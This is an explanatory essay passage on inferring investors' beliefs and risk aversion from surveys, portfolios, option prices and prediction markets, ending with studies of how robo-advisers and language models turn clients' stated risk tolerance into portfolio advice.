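A direct way to tell Ruth from Clara is to ask them what they expect. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) did this with American clients of Vanguard, one of the world's largest investment companies, and matched their answers to their accounts. Every two months from February 2017 to June 2020, the researchers asked clients what return they expected from the US stock market and how likely they thought various outcomes were, including a fall of more than 30%.

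The survey of Vanguard clients drew 46,419 responses, but only 2.5–4% of clients answered when first invited. Among those who had answered before, 10–15% answered each later survey. Vanguard could see what all its clients held but learned the beliefs of only the few who answered. Those clients had an average of $520,000 at Vanguard, about twice as much as those who didn't answer, and they traded more often.

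Their forecasts for the coming year averaged 4.6%, but a tenth of the answers were −1% or lower and a tenth were 10% or higher. An adviser that attributed one forecast to all its clients would therefore be wrong about most of them. Knowing a client's age, sex or wealth would help little, because these explained little of the disagreement. Beliefs tended to last, so a client's answer should remain useful for a while. Among people who had answered at least five times, stable differences between individuals accounted for almost half of the variation in one-year forecasts, while changes in the average forecast over time accounted for only 5%.

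Optimists held only slightly more stock. People who expected an extra percentage point of return had 0.69 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks. By Merton's rule, one extra point of expected return should raise the share by 1 / (risk aversion × variance) points, which is 6.25 points for a risk aversion of 4 and a variance of 0.04. Risk aversion would have to be 36 to explain a rise of only 0.69 points, and Giglio and colleagues note that experiments usually find values between 3 and 10.

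A risk aversion of 36 is also inconsistent with how much stock these people owned. With that risk aversion and an expected excess return of 6%, they would have held about 4% of their portfolios in stocks, but the average was 67.5%. An observer who assumed the same 6% return and looked only at that average would infer a risk aversion of about 2.2. The same accounts can therefore suggest that investors are unusually willing to take risks or extremely averse to them, depending on whether one looks at how much stock they own or at how their holdings vary with their beliefs.

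Imprecise survey answers explain part of the gap. The researchers had two measures of each person's forecast, the return she stated and the average implied by her probabilities, and the correlation between them was only 0.49. Using both to correct for random errors raised the estimated response from 0.69 to 1.18. The rest of the gap seems to come mostly from obstacles to acting on beliefs. The table shows corrected estimates for different groups and the risk aversion an observer would infer from each using Merton's rule.

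| Group | Extra points in stocks per extra point of expected return | Implied risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.18 | 21 |
| Trades less than 0.5% of her portfolio a month | 0.74 | 34 |
| Trades more than 4% a month | 1.76 | 14 |
| Has little confidence in her forecast | 0.81 | 31 |
| Is extremely confident in her forecast | 1.45 | 17 |
| Trades often, logs in often, is extremely confident, and pays no tax when she sells | 3.55 | 7 |

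The last group comes close to meeting Merton's assumptions, and its implied risk aversion is within the usual range, although the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.33. Taxes had a visible effect even within one person's finances. Among people with both types of account, the response to beliefs was 1.20 in ordinary accounts and 1.42 in tax-advantaged ones.

Some alternative explanations look weaker. Optimists might take their risks in accounts at other firms, or might be more risk-averse than pessimists. But Giglio and colleagues cite an earlier survey of Vanguard clients which suggests that their Vanguard accounts were fairly representative of their total holdings, and that differences in risk aversion were too small to explain the weak response.

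### What a trade reveals

These results are a problem for any method that infers preferences from portfolios, because such methods treat each portfolio as a recent decision. Among employees automatically enrolled in a Vanguard retirement plan, 89% still had all their money in the default fund a year later. An inverse optimiser would assign all of them nearly the same risk aversion, and that estimate would reflect the default fund's mix of assets more than the employees' preferences.

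Changes in beliefs did not predict whether people would trade in the next few months either. But when people did trade, their beliefs helped to predict whether they bought or sold stocks, and how much. When an investor's forecast rose by one point between two surveys, the share of her portfolio in stocks rose by 0.23 points on average, and by 0.59 points if she had traded in between. Among people who traded after adding new money worth at least a fifth of their account, the increase was 0.92 points.

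A learner should therefore give more weight to the portfolios of people who have just traded, particularly if they have just invested new money, and infer little from a portfolio that has been left unchanged. Knowing the person's forecast also helps, as long as the learner does not put it directly into Merton's formula. According to the formula, someone who expects stocks to lose money should own none. Yet the average relationship in the Vanguard data implies that a person who forecast a return of −1% held only about 4 percentage points less in stocks than a person with the average forecast. The formula could explain her holdings only with a negative risk aversion, meaning that she likes risk enough to accept a lower expected return for it. More likely, she hasn't got round to selling or doesn't trust her own forecast.

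### The probability in an option price

Firms that can't ask investors for their beliefs sometimes try to infer them from prices. A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, so it pays off when the market falls. Traders can combine several puts to build a contract that pays a fixed sum if the market crashes. Suppose a contract that pays $1 next year if there is a crash costs 20 cents, and one that pays $1 if there isn't costs 80 cents. If investors valued a dollar equally with or without a crash, these prices would imply that they think a crash is 20% likely.

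They may instead think a crash is 10% likely and value money more after one, because they will be poorer. If a dollar is then worth 2.25 times as much to them, they will accept odds of (0.1 × 2.25) to 0.9, which is also 1 to 4. Similarly, a farmer who wants insurance against drought overstates its probability when an experimenter pays for her forecast.

How much more a dollar is worth after a crash depends on risk aversion. If investors would be about 24% poorer after a crash than without one, the price fits all of these combinations:

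| Risk aversion | Value of a dollar after a crash, compared with no crash | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 10% |

### Ross's recovery theorem

Economists thought prices alone could not reveal both beliefs and preferences until Stephen Ross published conditions in 2015 under which they can. *Generalized Recovery* (2016), a working paper from the investment firm AQR, calls this kind of decoding the "Holy Grail" of financial economics. Ross's method uses prices for more than one starting point. In this invented example, each year is either calm or a crisis.

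| This year | Price of $1 if next year is calm | Price of $1 if next year is a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80 cents | 20 cents |
| Crisis | 20 cents | 44 cents |

If this year is calm, nobody can observe the second row directly. But Ross assumes that the same table applies every year, so researchers can work out the second row from the prices of contracts that pay after two years. A dollar to be paid if the year after next is calm must cost 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 cents, because next year could be calm or a crisis. Given the 68 cents and the first row, a researcher can solve for the 20 cents in the second. The 44 cents can be found in the same way from the price of a dollar to be paid if the year after next is a crisis.

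Ross also assumes that the value of a dollar depends only on whether the year is calm or a crisis, apart from a constant discount for waiting. Each price is then

discount factor × probability × (value of a dollar next year / value of a dollar this year)

The four unknowns are the probability of a crisis after a calm year, its probability after another crisis, the relative value of a dollar in a crisis, and the discount factor. Only one set of positive values fits the four prices in the table. The probability of a crisis is 10% after a calm year and about 50% after a crisis, a dollar is worth 2.25 times as much in a crisis as in a calm year, and the discount factor is 0.89. With n kinds of year, there are n² prices and n² unknowns, and the Perron–Frobenius theorem from matrix algebra guarantees that there is only one solution with positive values.

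Under the second assumption, a dollar is worth the same after a crisis as before it, as if people had recovered everything they lost. *Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2016) shows what goes wrong if some of the loss is permanent.

As an extreme case, suppose the true probability of a crisis is 10% every year, whatever happened the year before. Each crisis permanently makes people poorer and multiplies the value of a dollar by 2.25. A second crisis would multiply it by 2.25 again, so prices are the same after a crisis as after a calm year. With the same discount factor as before, both rows of the table are 80 cents and 20 cents. Under Ross's method, identical rows imply that a dollar is worth the same in a crisis as in a calm year. The method therefore gives a 20% probability of a crisis, twice the true figure, because it includes investors' dislike of crises in its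 estimate of their beliefs.

Borovička and colleagues point out that many standard models of asset prices include permanent effects of this kind. They also conclude from market data that the recovered probabilities differ from the actual ones, though they consider the recovered ones useful for studying how markets price long-term risks. The theorem is correct, but it depends on restricting what investors can want. The 2-by-2 example has as many prices as unknowns only because of that restriction, and a researcher who sees only the prices can't be sure the restriction holds.

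### Prices in prediction markets

A prediction market seems simpler. People trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, such as a candidate winning an election, and few of them have so much at stake that a dollar would be worth much more to them if the event happened. Shortly before the 2004 US presidential election, Marginal Revolution's *The Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004) reported that a contract on George W. Bush winning was trading at about 70% of its maximum payout. Most traders and researchers would have read this as the market's probability of a Bush win.

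*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) shows that a contract's price may be far from the average trader's belief, even if all traders are risk-neutral. If a contract that pays $1 when Bush wins trades at 70 cents, a risk-neutral trader spends her whole budget backing him if she puts his chances above 70%, and betting against him if she puts them below. If everyone has the same budget, each backer can buy (budget / 0.70) contracts and each opponent (budget / 0.30). Each contract for Bush must be matched by one against him, so there must be 70 backers for every 30 opponents. We can infer from the price only that 70% of traders put his chances above 70%.

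If these traders were all certain that he would win and the others all put his chances just below 70%, the average belief would be 91%. If these traders all put his chances just above 70% and the others were all certain he would lose, the average would be 49%. The price is the midpoint of this 42-point range of possible averages. It also can't be used to tell how much the traders disagree.

Manski's result depends on traders betting everything they have. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* replies that prices are usually close to the average belief in a broad class of models, and gives conditions under which the two are equal. They are equal, for example, when traders are equally wealthy and value money by its logarithm, so that each extra dollar matters less the more they have. These traders bet more the further their belief is from the price, instead of betting everything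 on a small difference. Suppose 70% of traders put Bush's chances at 72% and the other 30% put them at 10%, for an average of 53%. The price will be 70 cents if the traders don't mind risk, but 53 cents if they value money by its logarithm.

This may not matter much for forecasting. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objects that supporters of these markets never said the price was the average belief, only that it was a good predictor of the event, perhaps the best one. That is a fair defence, and an adviser could reasonably use such a price to improve its forecast. But even a perfect forecast would not reveal what Clara believed when she chose her portfolio.

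### AI advisers and the risk question

Most automated advisers avoid these inferences by asking clients about risk. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), they usually start with a questionnaire about a client's finances, goals and willingness to take risks. An algorithm then assigns the client to a risk category, and each category has a standard portfolio of funds. Researchers have found that some of the questions had no visible effect on the category. They also found that firms could give a client the same risk label but recommend substantially different portfolios. This could happen even if the firms agreed about the client, because their forecasts could differ. By Merton's rule, a firm that expects an excess return of 6% should put half of Ruth's savings in stocks, and one that expects 3% should put in a quarter.

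General-purpose language models also rely heavily on what clients say about their risk tolerance. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and had them build portfolios from 20 investment products. They then trained simpler programs to predict the recommendations. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. For GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, the weight was spread more evenly.

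Language models also have default attitudes to investment risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave risk questionnaires to three families of model without assigning them an investor profile. Llama's answers were fairly conservative, Gemini's were moderate and GPT's were moderately aggressive. All three changed their answers when assigned a different age, wealth or risk tolerance. A client who leaves out such details may therefore get advice that depends on which company's model she uses.

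People's answers to the risk question aren't stable either. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey that asked the same people about risk in 2007 and 2009, and 41% of them changed their answer. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven recent language models the profiles of 800 households, once with each answer and everything else unchanged. When the two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. When a model received the same profile and answer twice, the share moved by at most 4 points.

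The researchers then tried to make the advice steadier. In a scripted test, a client's answer moved by one level on a four-level scale, and she said either that she had ticked the wrong box or that she had changed her mind. The table shows the average results for the seven models.

| What the adviser did | Change in stock share caused by a mistaken answer | Response to a real change, compared with advising at once |
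|---|---|---|
| Advised at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Read a note that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Asked the client about the change | 1.9 points | 112% |

The note made the models give less weight to both mistakes and real changes. In the main audit, it also raised the average recommended share in stocks from 4% to 22% for people who had refused to take any risk. Having the models ask a question worked far better, though the replies in this test were unusually clear, and the researchers told the models what to ask.

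The question showed whether the client meant her answer, but not why she had changed it. The boldest option in the survey was to "take substantial financial risks expecting to earn substantial returns", which covers both willingness to take risks and expectations about returns. A woman who moved to a more cautious answer in 2009 might have become more afraid of losses, or she might have decided after the financial crisis that stocks were a poor investment. In both cases she would confirm the change, and the models would recommend fewer stocks. If she was just too pessimistic about returns, discussing her forecast would have been more useful.

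### Telling the client the odds

An adviser can try to remove the client's forecast from the problem by supplying its own. In *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026), an automated adviser first tells the client what it expects from the market. It then proposes an investment, which it can describe by its possible gains and losses and their probabilities. The client scores the proposal before the outcome is known and indicates whether it is too cautious or too aggressive. The adviser updates its estimate of her risk aversion and makes another proposal, repeating the process until she is satisfied.

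Wang and Wong describe this as a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning. They prove that one error-free score and its direction are enough to identify her risk aversion, which their model represents as a single number. If her scores contain random errors, the chance that she will accept the next proposal still approaches 100% as the exchange continues. They also argue that a mistake in the adviser's market model need not distort what the adviser learns about her, because she is judging the gains, losses and probabilities it described to her.

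This works if she accepts the stated odds, but a client may well doubt a company's stock market forecast. If Clara hears that stocks will earn 6% above the safe rate but still expects 3%, she will call any portfolio with more than half in stocks too aggressive. Her scores will be consistent, and the adviser will again conclude that her risk aversion is 3.

The consequences would grow if the adviser also traded for her. Wang and Wong's system reuses the learned preference and can adapt its recommendations to new market conditions without asking her again. If its forecast fell from 6% to 4%, it would put a third of her savings in stocks, although someone with her real risk aversion and the same forecast should hold two-thirds. She might not notice anything wrong, because she would expect a sensible adviser to sell stocks after a worse forecast.

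The adviser could ask Clara what she expects before it gives its own forecast. If she said 3%, Merton's rule would give her correct risk aversion of 1.5. But if she had just read a gloomy article and said 1%, the rule would give 0.5, and the adviser, using its own forecast of 6%, would recommend that she borrow to hold three times her savings in stocks. It would be safer to treat her answer as a sign that they disagree about the market, and to settle that disagreement before inferring how much risk she wants.
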